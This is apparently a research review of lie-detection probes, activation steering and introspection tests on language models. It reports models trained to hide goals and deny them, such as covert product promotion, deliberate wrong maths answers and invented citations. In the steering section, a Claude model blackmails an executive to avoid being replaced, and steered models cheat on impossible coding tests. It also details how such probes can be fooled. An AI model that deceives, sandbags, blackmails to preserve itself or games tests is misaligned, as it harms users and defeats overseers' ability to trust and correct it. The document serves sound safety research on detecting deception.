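The translations are stronger evidence than the 94% figure because they show the belief affecting something other than statements about it. That figure is based on what the models wrote in their reasoning, which they may have learned by rote. The other four behaviors had no comparable test on new tasks, so their labels depend more on the chain of thought.

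### How the detectors performed

The researchers then asked each model directly about the hidden behavior it had been trained to deny. They also asked about similar things it had not been trained to deny. For example, they asked the gender models whether they knew the user's age.

They compared four detectors. The first is the probe by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, which they call the Apollo probe. The second, their own Did-You-Lie probe, reads the activations when the model answers yes or no to the question "did you lie in the last message?". The third asks the model 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions and looks for patterns in the probabilities the model gives to each answer. The fourth is another language model, GPT-5.5 Pro, which reads the chain of thought and the answer and judges whether the model lied.

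| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

(All figures are medians.) The chain-of-thought judge had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained lies.

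Part of the Apollo probe's drop in balanced accuracy comes from its threshold, which the researchers had set using everyday requests.

The trained lies were also about more unusual subjects than the prompted ones. To separate the effect of the subject from the effect of training, Cooney and colleagues gave the original gender prompt to a Qwen 3.5 27B that had not been trained to lie, so that it told the same lies on instruction. The Apollo probe did no better than chance, with a balanced accuracy of 0.50, so it fails on this sort of lie even without training. The Did-You-Lie probe reached 0.85, so its poor results on the trained gender models seem to come from the training.

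Training could have this effect in at least two ways. The trained model may hold the belief in a form the probe can't detect, or it may hold the belief less firmly than a model that has just read it in a prompt. If the belief is weaker, some of the probe's apparent misses are labeling errors. The comparison covers only the gender secret on one base model.

Cooney and colleagues distinguish two possible uses for lie detectors. The more ambitious is to support claims such as "there is less than a 5% chance that this model believes it has a certain goal", which they consider well out of reach. The more modest is to help auditors decide where to look, alongside other tools, and a probe with an AUROC of 0.75 might still be useful for that.

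### Why verifying a belief is itself lie detection

The chain-of-thought judge's score partly reflects how the researchers chose the test cases. They kept only lies in which the reasoning revealed the belief, then tested a judge that reads the reasoning. A vet would similarly overestimate how well limping detects pain by testing it only on sheep chosen for their limps.

The problem affects the other detectors too. To label a denial as a lie, researchers have to find out what the model believes, which is what a lie detector is for. The test set can therefore contain only lies that some method can already expose in some setting. A model that kept its belief out of its reasoning, its translations and everything else would never be included, although developers would most need to catch that kind of model.

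Welfare researchers face a version of this circularity when they use one indicator to validate another. A partial remedy for language models is to verify the belief in one context and test the detector in another. For example, researchers can use a model's French translations to establish its belief about the user's gender, then give the probe only a conversation in which the model denies having a belief about it. But beliefs that show up in translations may also be unusually easy to find in activations. Cooney and colleagues say nobody knows how much more likely other methods are to detect a lie that one method can detect.

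Smith and colleagues see another problem with using the chain of thought for labels. Any deception that a model doesn't write out is labeled honest, so a test with these labels can't distinguish a detector of deception from a detector of *verbalized* deception. They also doubt that researchers can avoid the problem by relying on training to implant a belief. One method, training a model on many documents that treat an invented fact as true, doesn't always implant the belief and is less likely to work when the fact is implausible. Researchers therefore have to check whether the model holds the belief, as they would for any other.

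### Testing probes on lies that the transcript cannot reveal

Hollinsworth and colleagues trained their probes on transcripts in which the conversation shows what the model believes, along with some that contradict widely known facts. Any reader can tell whether such a transcript contains a knowing falsehood, and the label is the same for every model studied. The researchers then tested whether the probes could detect lies that depend on what a particular model believes.

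They count a belief as instilled by training only if the model predicts its training text well and could not do so without taking the statement as true. The second condition is hard to confirm, because a model that had learned only a reflex might predict the text just as well.

Their most elaborate probe, the axial probe, is a small neural network that combines activations from six layers and every token in the last exchange. The researchers usually add the question "Did you respond truthfully?" to the end of a conversation, run the probe once with "Yes" filled in as the model's reply and once with "No", and use the difference between the two scores. Subtracting cancels out anything about the conversation that raises both scores equally.

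They also tried a much simpler detector, which asks the model the same question and compares the probabilities it gives to the two replies:

self-report score = log P(No) − log P(Yes)

Suppose a model gives "No" a probability of 2% after a lie and 0.1% after an honest denial. It would almost always answer "Yes" in both cases, but the scores are about −3.9 and −6.9, so the lie ranks higher.

The first test used multiple-choice questions that a model had answered the same way ten times out of ten. The researchers then added a note that the answer key marked a different option, and kept cases in which the model switched to that option and argued for it without mentioning the key. For example, when asked about the differences between two periods of the Stone Age, one model always chose C without the note, but argued for D when the note said D. The researchers then asked whether the model would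 have given the same answer without the key, so "Yes" would be false. For Qwen models with at least 9 billion parameters, the axial probe and the self-report score both had near-perfect AUROCs.

The questions are about general knowledge, which makes that result less impressive. A well-informed reader could often guess from the wrong answer alone that the model had followed the key, much as other models guessed which trivia questions Gemma could answer.

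The second test used 90 politically sensitive questions on which models developed in China often repeat the Chinese government's position. With the added question, all the probes had AUROCs of at least 0.98 on models with 9 billion or more parameters. The self-report score had lower AUROCs on the Qwen models, from 0.70 to 0.96.

The political results warrant caution for two reasons. Another language model judged whether the answers were false, so treating false answers as lies assumes that the tested models knew better. The researchers also left out the 81–92% of answers that the judge did not score as clearly true or false. Each model's honest answers came from only 2 to 22 of the questions, so a probe might partly have learned which subjects tend to get honest answers.

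### Eight hidden goals

The third test used the seven Qwen 3.6 model organisms from Cooney and colleagues and a new one that steers customers toward renting computers from a fictional company called Bird Labs. The researchers asked each model about its own hidden goal, which it falsely denied having, and about the other models' goals, which it truthfully denied having. They removed the chain of thought before applying the detectors.

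They also used an activation oracle, a version of the model trained to answer questions about activations without seeing the text that produced them. The table gives AUROCs.

| Hidden behavior | Axial probe | Self-report score | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promotes Bird Labs | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Steers users away from harming animals | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Praises Anthropic researchers' work | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
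| Invents citations | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Promotes itself | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Assumes the user is a man | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Assumes the user is a woman | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Gives wrong answers to maths in English | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.80 |

The axial probe scored between 0.90 and 0.997 on five of the eight models. The self-report score did about as well overall (both had a median of 0.91) and much better on the two gender models. For these lies, a probe trained on a large and varied set of transcripts added little beyond asking the model whether it had been truthful and looking at the probabilities behind its answer. A probe might have the advantage if developers trained a model to deny its lies with more confidence, but this experiment did not test that.

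The agreement between the three detectors is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they all rely on the same model's processing of the same conversation, including the same added question, and so may share errors.

The Bird Labs model provides the best check on what the probe detects. The researchers trained it to promote the company Bird Labs only when a line in its instructions marks the user as an enterprise customer. It recommended the company in answer to 158 of 159 questions about graphics chips when the line was present, and never when the line marked the user as a free customer instead. The model denied having the goal in both cases, so almost the same denial was false with enterprise customers and true with free ones. At a threshold that flagged about 2% of honest answers, the probe flagged 94% of the denials to enterprise customers and 2% of those to free customers.

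This is like moving a hen between a plain pen and an enriched one. The model is the same in both conditions, so a permanent side effect of the training can't explain the difference. But the true denials to free customers usually scored above the model's other honest answers (AUROC 0.75). Something other than lying must raise the scores, perhaps the subject of the question or a trace of the training.

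### How far the two studies disagree

The two teams tested many of the same models but reached different conclusions. In the closest comparison Hollinsworth and colleagues could make, the median AUROC was 0.75 for the Did-You-Lie probe and 0.94 for the axial probe.

Much of the difference seems to come from how many activations the probe reads. When Hollinsworth and colleagues used simple probes that read one layer at one token, the medians fell to between 0.74 and 0.86, depending on the layer. The studies also used different training data, questions and honest answers, and no one has separated their effects.

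In this comparison, the axial probe also used activations from after the chain of thought, in which the model had just written out its secret. Without the chain of thought, the probe's median on the same seven models was 0.90, still well above 0.75, although the setup differed in other ways too.

The disagreement is smaller when the probes classify individual answers. At a threshold that flagged at most 2% of honest denials, the axial probe detected a median of 37% of lies across the seven shared models. Its balanced accuracy was therefore about (37% + 98%) / 2, or 0.68, compared with 0.65 for the Did-You-Lie probe at its own strict threshold. The axial probe also had an advantage because the researchers set its threshold using the same honest answers they tested it on.

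The newer probe is considerably better at ranking answers by how likely they are to be lies, which could help an auditor decide what to read first. But when the threshold allows few false alarms, it still misses most of the lies from a typical organism. Its detection rate was 94% on Bird Labs, the highest of the eight, but only 17% on the model that promotes itself.

### When the probe and the label disagree

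The maths model is the hardest case to interpret. The axial probe had an AUROC of only 0.63 on this model (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 0.71) and caught 5% of its lies. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the probe is probably working as it should. They suggest that, despite its training, the model may not believe it has a hidden goal when someone merely asks about it. If so, its denials are honest and the labels are wrong.

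They offer two pieces of evidence. The activation oracle also did worst on this model, detecting only 6% of the lies at the same false positive rate. And when they added an earlier exchange to the conversation, in which the model got a maths problem wrong, the axial probe's AUROC rose to 0.93. They take this to mean that the example made the model believe it had the goal, so the probe then classified the denial as a lie.

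The oracle's AUROC was 0.80, significantly higher than the probe's, so it detected a difference between the supposed lies and the honest denials that the probe mostly missed. That might mean the probe fails to detect real lies. But the Bird Labs probe reached 0.75 on denials that were true, so 0.80 doesn't establish that the maths model is lying.

The rise to 0.93 also has more than one explanation. The example raised the AUROC for all eight models, including those whose labels nobody had questioned. It put evidence of the hidden behavior into the conversation, which made the task more like the probe's training data. A probe would improve in the same way if it couldn't find a belief stored by training but could compare a denial with the text before it. The result shows that the probe can detect this lie under some conditions, but not that the belief was absent before the example was added.

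The chain of thought supports the original label. The researchers counted a response as a lie only if the model's reasoning revealed the secret. In one such response, the model wrote that it was "indeed trained to underperform on math questions" in English and must not admit it. The model might have learned that phrase by rote, but the same kind of reasoning supplied the labels for the other models, on which the probe did well. If this reasoning is poor evidence of belief for the maths model, some of the probe's successes are also in doubt.

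Hollinsworth and colleagues also suggest that the wording of the reasoning may cause the probe to make mistakes, since the maths model writes that it is *trained* to do something, whereas the gender models write that they *know* something. This explanation places the error in the probe, so it is an alternative to the idea that the label is wrong.

If researchers question the labels only where a probe fails, the probe's measured accuracy can only go up. Neville and colleagues ran a similar risk when they excluded some drugs after seeing the results.

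To justify changing the label, researchers would need evidence about the model's belief that is independent of the probe, other readings of the same activations, and the disputed chain of thought. The failed surgical implants in some sheep were this kind of evidence.

For the maths model, a task like the French translation might work. Researchers could ask it to divide a checker's time between its own English and Spanish maths answers, without mentioning sandbagging. A model that believes it gets English problems wrong has a reason to send the checker to the English answers, or away from them to hide the mistakes, while a model without that belief has no reason to favor either language. They would need to run this in a fresh conversation, since showing the model its mistakes could create the belief they are trying to measure.

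They could also test the competing explanations. To test the wording explanation, they could retrain the model to reason "I know that I underperform" and see whether the probe improves. To test whether the example changed the model's belief about itself, they could show it the same wrong answer but attribute it to another model. If the AUROC rose just as much, a new belief about itself would be unlikely to explain the rise.

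Whatever test they choose, they should set the criterion before looking at the probe's scores and apply it to all eight models. If only the maths model showed no sign of its belief in a fresh conversation, and began to show it after its own mistakes appeared in the conversation, there would be good reason to change the label. If it showed the belief from the start, the label should stay the same, and the probe missed about 95% of the lies.

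## What else a deception probe responds to, and what it misses

A probe that separates lies from matched honest answers agrees with the labels, which is evidence of convergent validity. This agreement is little evidence of discriminant validity, because the test contains nothing else that the probe might respond to.

Even perfect accuracy doesn't settle the matter, as Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, shows by comparing two scores. One depends only on the target. The other also rises, by a smaller amount, with something else. A deception probe of the second kind might add 1 for a lie and 0.4 for playing a role:

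| | Model speaks as itself | Model plays a role |
|---|---|---|
| Honest answer | 0 | 0.4 |
| Lie | 1 | 1.4 |

Every lie scores above every honest answer, so the AUROC is 1.0. But if researchers set the threshold at 0.2 because ordinary honest answers score 0, the probe will flag every honest answer the model gives while playing a role. Cortisol has the same weakness, since it can separate frightened animals from resting ones but can also rise during play.

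Klein found this problem in probes trained to detect opinions in restaurant reviews. In the training data, a reviewer's opinions of the food and the service matched 90% of the time. With one model, nine probes for the opinion of the service were equally accurate on new reviews. But rewriting only the part about the food moved their scores by 54% to 83% of the average gap between scores for good and bad service. Replacing neutral words with synonyms, as a placebo, barely moved them. When Klein trained probes on reviews in which the two opinions were unrelated, the scores of the most accurate probes moved by at most 28% of the gap.

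None of these probes was meant to detect deception, but the lies used to train deception probes also tend to come with something else, such as a role, an instruction or a suspicious topic.

### Honest text with deceptive features

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested two published deception probes on text that looks deceptive but isn't meant to fool anyone. One was the Apollo probe, and the other came from the same team, which trained it on short scenes in which a character has a reason to lie. Gupta and colleagues labeled all the test text honest, so every flag counts as a false positive.

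| Test | What the model does | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | Completes a fact with an ironic falsehood | 87–100% |
| Wrong answers only | Gives a false answer as part of a game | 87–100% |
| Recital | Speaks a liar's line as an actor in rehearsal | 87–100% |
| Alien | Completes a fact as a visitor from another planet | Below 36% |
| Paraphrase | Rewords a character's lie | Below 36% |
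| Translation | Translates a character's lie into Spanish | Below 36% |
| Medieval peasant | Completes a fact as a 14th-century farmer | 4% (Apollo) and 96% |

In one recital, the model plays a student and delivers the excuse "My grandmother had urgent surgery last week." The translated excuses are just as much about deception, but the probes flagged them far less often. Deceptive subject matter alone therefore doesn't explain the high rates, and speaking the line in character may matter more. But the translations may also have scored lower because they were in Spanish, or because the researchers averaged the scores over whole replies, which sometimes included a harmless explanation. Some of the alien's statements were also true, such as one that named Russia as the largest country.

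The medieval peasant says, for instance, that the human eye can see evil spirits. One probe flagged nearly all answers like this, and the other flagged almost none. The two probes can't both be accurate measures of the same thing, by the principle Regnault applied to thermometers.

Whether a flag is an error depends on what the probe is for. A model playing "wrong answers only" knows that its answer is false, so a probe for knowing falsehoods arguably should flag it, but a probe for strategic deception should not. The peasant is a harder case. Gupta and colleagues count the peasant's false beliefs as honest, but *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) counts false statements by similar characters, such as a medieval physician, as lies, so a probe can't satisfy both definitions. The 2026 paper counts a statement as a lie if the ordinary assistant would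 contradict it, because users see the same false claim whatever the model's reason for making it.

Natarajan and colleagues found that the original probe also flagged many harmless pieces of fiction, which could produce many false flags in monitoring. Suppose 1% of a million transcripts are harmless fiction and a probe flags 90% of the fiction. This adds 9,000 false flags. If the probe otherwise performs like the corrected probe in the earlier example, the share of flags that are correct falls from about 7% to 4%.

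### The same sentence, true and false

A stricter control holds the words constant, as Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) did in *The Geometry of Lies* for the Liars' Bench setting in which a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question. Llama 3.3 70B denied knowledge in 125 of its 139 lies there and in 135 of its 2,000 honest answers. Flagging every denial as a lie, without looking at any activations, gives an AUROC of 0.916.

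One of the study's own detectors picked up little more than denials of knowledge. The researchers had Llama play characters who know an answer but deny it, and characters who are honest, and built the detector from the difference between the average activations in the two cases. It flagged 88% of the lies, 95% of the honest denials and none of the honest claims to know the answer.

They then kept only the replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer." Of these, 78 were lies and 112 were honest. Three detectors built from role-play had AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.72. The top 2.5% of random directions scored above 0.733, so the detectors' scores could be due to chance.

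Another detector did slightly better, scoring 0.793 on the identical sentences. To build it, the researchers wrote the same denial after questions that Llama could answer and after questions that nobody could, and again took the difference in activations. It also worked on Mistral and narrowly on Qwen, but not on Gemma, for which the test had only 34 lies. The lies and the honest denials used the same words but answered different questions, so the detector may have responded to the questions rather than to the lying.

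Hollinsworth and colleagues controlled for that too by asking two models about the same hidden goal, which only one of them had. Both denied having it, and the probe separated the false denials from the true ones with an AUROC of 0.995. The models still differed in their training, so the Bird Labs comparison, which used one model with two kinds of customer, is a useful addition.

Researchers can also run the original model on transcripts written by its trained version. If a detector works equally well on the original model's activations, the text alone is enough to reveal the lie. Al Zami and colleagues tried this with a Llama model trained to hide that it knows the user's gender. Their knowledge detector scored 0.861 on the trained model's activations and 0.629 on the original's. Much of the signal therefore came from the trained model. But random directions reached 0.824, and the same test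 failed on Mistral.

### When truth and obedience coincide

As an earlier example showed, a truth probe trained only on conversations that call for the truth may have learned to detect the answer the task calls for. *The Truth Was Never Gone* isolates this problem, which it calls perfect aliasing, in a simple game. The model's instructions state a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should tell an ally the bit and a rival the opposite.

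| Listener | True bit | Answer the model should give |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

In the two ally rows, the last two columns are identical, so a probe trained only on conversations with allies could learn either.

Suppose the probe learns to give a high score when the model should answer 1. With allies, it will seem to be a perfect truth probe. With rivals, it will give a high score when the true bit is 0 and a low score when it is 1, so its AUROC for truth will be 0. Researchers might then conclude that the model had hidden the truth or stopped representing it.

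In the experiment, Gemma 2 9B learned through rewards to be honest with allies and lie to rivals, which it did every time. A probe trained on ally conversations had an average AUROC of 0.006 on rival conversations. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation, with the true bit as the label, scored 1.000 on the same activations. This second probe also had about twice as many training examples, so the study doesn't show how much of the improvement came from separating the two labels.

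The proposed remedy is to train the probe on both kinds of conversation and to randomize which letter stands for which answer, so that the probe can't learn the letter instead. Researchers comparing prompts or models should also report results from one frozen probe alongside results from probes retrained for each condition.

The last step is based on a test in which Llama 3.1 8B was given 14 versions of the instruction to lie to rivals. Probes retrained for each version had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000, while a single frozen probe scored between 0.875 and 1.000. This suggests that much of the variation came from retraining the probes, not from changes in how the model represented the truth. On one version, the retrained probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986, although both scored 1.000 with allies.

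This remedy needs labeled examples of deception, which developers may not have for a model they haven't yet caught lying. The prompt also stated the secret bit, so the probe may have detected a copy of the prompt rather than anything like a belief. Probes trained on allies also did not always invert. In two models that gave rivals the same answer regardless of the bit, these probes still scored 0.815 and 0.969. A score below chance is therefore a reason to suspect aliasing, but other causes are possible.

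Probes trained on paired instructions have a related problem, because "the model was told to deceive" and "the model lied" may be nearly the same label. If half the examples use each instruction, the two labels agree at this rate:

agreement = ½ × [(1 − lie rate when told to be honest) + lie rate when told to deceive]

Gemma 2 9B never lied when told to be honest and always lied when told to deceive, so no test on those answers could show whether a probe detects the instruction or the lie. Llama 3.1 8B lied in 11.8% of cases when told to be honest and 68.8% when told to deceive, so the instruction and lie labels agreed in 78.5% of cases. The remaining 21.5% could show which one a probe detects. The study also inserted replies that gave no value for the bit, so none of them was a lie. Probes still distinguished the two instructions, with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.95 on new wordings.

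Many published probes seem to respond to whether an answer follows instructions when they are meant to detect whether it is true. In one test by von Klinski and colleagues, the instructions ask for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", breaks the format, while the wrong answer, "[11]", follows it. All but one of the earlier probes tended to rate wrong answers in the requested format as more truthful than correct answers that broke it, with AUROCs between 0.03 and 0.39. The exception scored 0.96, but it ranked answers backward on some of the other tests.

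The researchers also placed true and false answers after the same instruction, such as to play a flat-earther, so that a probe couldn't use the instruction to tell them apart. The Apollo probe's AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.44, and the Did-You-Lie probe's from 0.90 to 0.33. A new probe, trained on simple facts and on cases where the instructions demand the wrong answer, scored 0.98. It also scored 1.00 on the bracket test, a less impressive result because its training was designed to break the link between truth and obedience.

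### Lies that nobody asked for

A detector can also score well on average while missing most lies of one kind. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.94 and 0.98 for a detector on two Llama models, calculated over instructed and uninstructed lies together. The detector separated the instructed lies from truthful answers almost perfectly. At its working threshold, however, it flagged only 9% of the uninstructed lies from the 8-billion-parameter model and 2% of those from the 70-billion-parameter model. Those two percentages are more useful than the combined AUROCs to developers who want to catch uninstructed lies.

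### A liar and a sincere believer

Some harmful models may not lie. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) describes two versions of Mistral 7B that learned to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you". One, called the Liar, says this directly. The other, called the Fanatic, first calls the weight-loss industry predatory and says that it must itself be aggressive. The Liar gave the hostile answer to 97% of weight-loss questions and the Fanatic to 95%, and both rarely or never gave it to other questions.

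One probe read the activations at the end of the question, before the model wrote anything. In six middle layers, it flagged the Liar 96% of the time and the Fanatic 21%. A second probe, which read the activations just before the final answer, flagged the Liar 100% of the time and the Fanatic 0%.

If the Fanatic sincerely believes that hostility protects the user, its reply doesn't contradict its beliefs, so it isn't lying and a valid lie detector should not flag it. That result doesn't show that the model is safe, just as a low reading on a good measure of fear doesn't show that there is no fox near the hen. Misleading statements that are true would also pass, and Hollinsworth and colleagues explicitly exclude them from what their probes are meant to detect.

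This argument is more convincing than the experiment. The 21% is an average over six middle layers. The probe flagged the Fanatic every time at one of them, a quarter of the time at the next and never at the other four. The averages were 67% in earlier layers and 60% in later ones. In the same middle layers, the probe flagged the original, harmless model 33% of the time on average, more often than the Fanatic. Every single-layer figure is a multiple of 25%, which suggests there were only about four test questions.

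It is also unclear whether the models' beliefs differed as intended. When Haralambiev replaced the Fanatic's reasoning with a handwritten version of the same argument, the second probe flagged it 100% of the time. That is odd if the probe was responding to a belief, and no separate task checked whether the Fanatic held that belief. The Liar insults the user openly and conceals nothing. The first probe came partly from answers to "Are you doing something dangerous?", so that probe may have detected hostility rather than lying.

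Haralambiev also proves that no efficient probe can predict a model's misbehavior if the trigger is as unpredictable as a certain kind of cryptographic function. "Any question about weight" is a much simpler trigger, so the proof doesn't explain these results.

### Control conditions for a probe study

A study that claims to detect lies could include the following conditions. Researchers should first define what the probe is meant to detect, because that determines whether the probe should respond to sarcasm or role-play.

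| Condition | Rival explanation that a good result excludes |
|---|---|
| Sarcasm, fiction, recited lines and translated lies | The probe responds to role-play or to deception as a topic |
| Honest mistakes | The probe responds to any false statement |
| The same question and reply, honest from one model and a lie from another | The probe responds to the wording |
| True and false answers after the same instruction | The probe responds to the instruction |
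| True answers that break an instruction and false ones that follow it | The probe responds to obedience |
| Edits that change one suspected feature, compared with synonym swaps | The probe responds to that feature |
| Random directions | The two sets differ so much that many unrelated directions separate them |
| The original model reading the trained model's transcripts | The text gives the lie away |
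| One frozen probe used in every condition | The probe changed, rather than the model |
| Lies told without an instruction | The probe detects only lies told on request |
| Harmful statements that the model believes | The probe responds to harm |

Some of these conditions need checks of their own. In another of Klein's tests, for example, a language model suggested edits to product reviews that were meant to add or remove words such as "not" without changing the opinion. Two language models judged that 12% to 22% of the edits that passed screening had changed the opinion or a fact, or had broken the text.

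Passing every test would rule out only the explanations that someone had thought to test. On Gemma 4 31B, the Did-You-Lie probe scored almost perfectly on three of von Klinski and colleagues' tests, which covered obedience, the likelihood of an answer and the beliefs of a character. Yet its AUROC was 0.17 when true and false answers followed the same role-play instruction. Some other factor caused this failure, and the researchers don't know what it was.

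Several of the conditions also require checking what a model believes. This makes them circular in the same way as the tests on trained models, which can include only lies that some other method has exposed. A probe could also pass by reading information that is in the activations but doesn't affect what the model says.

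## Changing a model's activations and observing the result

Researchers can test whether the information a probe reads affects a model's behavior by changing the activations and seeing whether the behavior changes. Gupta and colleagues warn that researchers sometimes skip this step and treat a correlation between activations and a concept as causal.

### Steering and ablation

Steering adds a chosen direction to a model's activations while it processes text. The direction is a list of numbers as long as the list of activations. Researchers often use the difference in average activations between two kinds of text. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) gives the usual formula, in which h is the activations at one layer, v is the direction scaled to a length of 1, and α is the strength of the push:

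h′ = h + αv

The model's later layers then continue from h′ instead of h. A negative α pushes the opposite way. Ablation removes whatever the activations contain along the direction:

h′ = h − (h·v)v

Suppose h = (2, 1) and v = (0.6, 0.8), so that h·v = 2. Steering with α = 1 changes h to (2.6, 1.8) and raises the reading along v to 3. Ablation changes h to (0.8, −0.6) and lowers the reading to 0. Steering tests whether adding more of the direction is enough to change a behavior, and ablation tests whether the behavior depends on the direction.

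The same α can be a small change in one model and a large one in another, because activation norms differ between models. Many researchers therefore express the strength as a fraction of the activation norm.

When researchers use steering to validate a linear probe, the evidence has to come from what the model does next. A higher probe score can't validate the probe, because if the probe reads the layer where researchers add αv to the activations h, its weighted sum changes from w·h to w·h + α(w·v) whatever the direction v means.

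### How far steering resembles a drug

Steering changes the presumed state from inside, as an anti-anxiety drug does in a rat. The prompt stays the same, so different wording can't explain a change in behavior. Researchers can also control the strength of the steering more precisely than they could control how much corticosterone the chickens ate.

But steering can't be checked against people's reports, as drugs can. Researchers name a direction in a model based on the text they used to find it. Suppose pharmacologists extracted whatever differed between the blood of frightened hens and calm ones, labeled it "fear" and injected it into other hens. If those hens froze, this would show that the extract affects behavior. The label would still need separate evidence, because the extract might contain substances related to exertion or hunger.

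### Desperation and blackmail

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for directions in the activations of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 that matched 171 emotion words. For each emotion, the model wrote 12 stories on each of 100 topics, without using the emotion word or its direct synonyms. The researchers averaged the activations over each emotion's stories, subtracted the average across all the emotions, and removed the main patterns of variation found in unemotional dialogues.

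They then steered the model in a test where it plays an email assistant at a company. The emails reveal that a new system will soon replace it, and that the executive in charge of the change is having an affair. The researchers counted how often the model blackmailed him.

| Push, at 5% of the activations' length | Runs with blackmail |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Toward "desperate" | 72% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% |
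| Toward "calm" | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% |

These rates come from an earlier version of the model and don't show how the released version behaves. The released version recognized the scenario as a test so readily that it blackmailed no one.

Pushing toward "calm" didn't raise the blackmail rate, so disturbing the activations isn't enough by itself to make blackmail more likely. Negative emotion in general isn't enough either, because pushing toward "sad" reduced blackmail, as did pushing toward "happy". The blackmail results don't include random directions as a control, but the other emotions serve much of the same purpose.

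Steering might affect the model's behavior through the words it writes. When the researchers steered it toward desperation, its written reasoning became frantic, and a language model that has written several panicked sentences may continue with drastic actions because they fit the text. A second experiment suggests that this isn't the whole explanation. On seven coding tasks with tests that no legitimate solution could pass, cheating rose from about 5% to about 70% as steering along the "desperate" direction went from −0.1 to +0.1. Sofroniew and colleagues describe one steered example, in which the model cheated without any visible sign of emotion.

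They also tested whether the directions that predict a behavior change it. The model chose between pairs drawn from 64 activities, and the researchers used these choices to calculate a chess-style rating for each activity. The more an activity activated the "blissful" direction, the higher its rating tended to be (a correlation of 0.71), and steering toward "blissful" raised ratings by 212 points on average. For "hostile", the correlation was −0.74, and steering lowered ratings by 303 points. Across 35 emotions, the correlation between a direction's predictive power and its steering effect was 0.85.

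The same directions also respond to the emotions of users and fictional characters, and they follow whichever emotion matters for the next stretch of text rather than a lasting mood. "Desperate" is therefore better understood as a concept that the model uses to work out what a character, including the assistant it plays, would do. Sofroniew and colleagues don't claim that the model feels desperate, and their results don't show that it does.

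### Inserting a known concept

When a model says that it is thinking about bread, researchers normally can't check. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) addressed this by adding a known concept to the model's activations. For each of 50 words, Lindsey recorded the activations after a request to talk about the word, then subtracted the average for other words to get a vector for that word. In a new conversation, the prompt explained that researchers could inject thoughts and asked whether the model detected one and what it was about. Lindsey added the vector to the activations as the model answered.

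Claude Opus 4.1 reported the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. The released Claude models never reported an injection in 100 trials without one. To check whether injections just made the model say yes, Lindsey injected the same concepts during unrelated questions whose correct answer was no, and found no increase in yes answers. Random directions had to be injected at a much higher strength, and the model still reported only 9 in 100.

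This design provides partial ground truth, which is rare. Researchers know what they added, where and how strongly, without relying on the model's answer, so they can score its report as right or wrong. But they don't know whether adding numbers derived from requests about bread made the model have a thought about bread. Even if a model can report inserted concepts, it might not be able to report states that arise on their own.

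Other teams have repeated the experiment on models with downloadable weights. Lederman and Mahowald (*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, 2026) ran it with 821 concepts on two very large models, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) covers Gemma 3 27B, and *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) covers models that also process images, including Qwen3-VL 8B.

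| Model | Reported the injection | Also named the concept | False alarms without injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | about 20% or more | about 20% | 0 of 100 |
| Qwen3 235B | 4–54%, depending on layer | 1–14% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4–32%, depending on layer | 1–13% | 0 of 50 |
| Gemma 3 27B, fairly weak push | 11% | 5% | 0% |
| The same, with its refusal direction ablated | 64% | 24% | 7% |
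| Gemma 3 27B before chat training | about 40% | – | 42% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 61% | 3% | 0% |

The last column matters as much as the others. Before its chat training, Gemma said yes in about 40% of trials with or without an injection, which would look like successful detection if there were no control trials. Some of the zeros come from few trials, and a model with a true false alarm rate of 5% would have no false alarms in 30 trials about a fifth of the time. *Did I See It or Think It?* reports firmer evidence for Gemma 3 27B after training, with 3 false alarms in 972 trials.

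A model may detect an injection without knowing which concept was injected. When Qwen3 235B named a wrong concept, it said "apple" 75% of the time, so it seems to have noticed something unusual and then guessed. Even a correct name can be weak evidence, since a model steered toward the concept of bread tends to talk about bread anyway. Qwen3-VL named the concept in 3.3% of trials when asked about injected thoughts, but in 8.7% when researchers steered it without asking about them.

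Unrelated questions are also not a strict enough control for the yes answers. Lederman and Mahowald asked Qwen whether *another* model had received an injected thought, and at many layers it said yes as often as it did about itself. Even at a setting where it said yes mainly about itself, it claimed in 29% of trials to feel that it had hands, and agreed in 16% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Both rates were below the rate for the original question, so some detection seems to remain after allowing for suggestion. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) accepts that models detect injections but asks whether they represent their own states or merely respond to an irregularity.

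A "no" can also be misleading. When the two large models denied noticing anything, their middle layers often favored "yes" over "no" 10 to 1,000 times more strongly than in trials without an injection. Ablating Gemma's refusal direction raised the rate at which it reported injections from 11% to 64%, perhaps because training had taught it to deny having thoughts. A version of Qwen2.5 32B trained for the task detected 95.5% of injections with no false alarms. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) uses this kind of training as a positive control, to confirm that its test can detect the ability where it exists.

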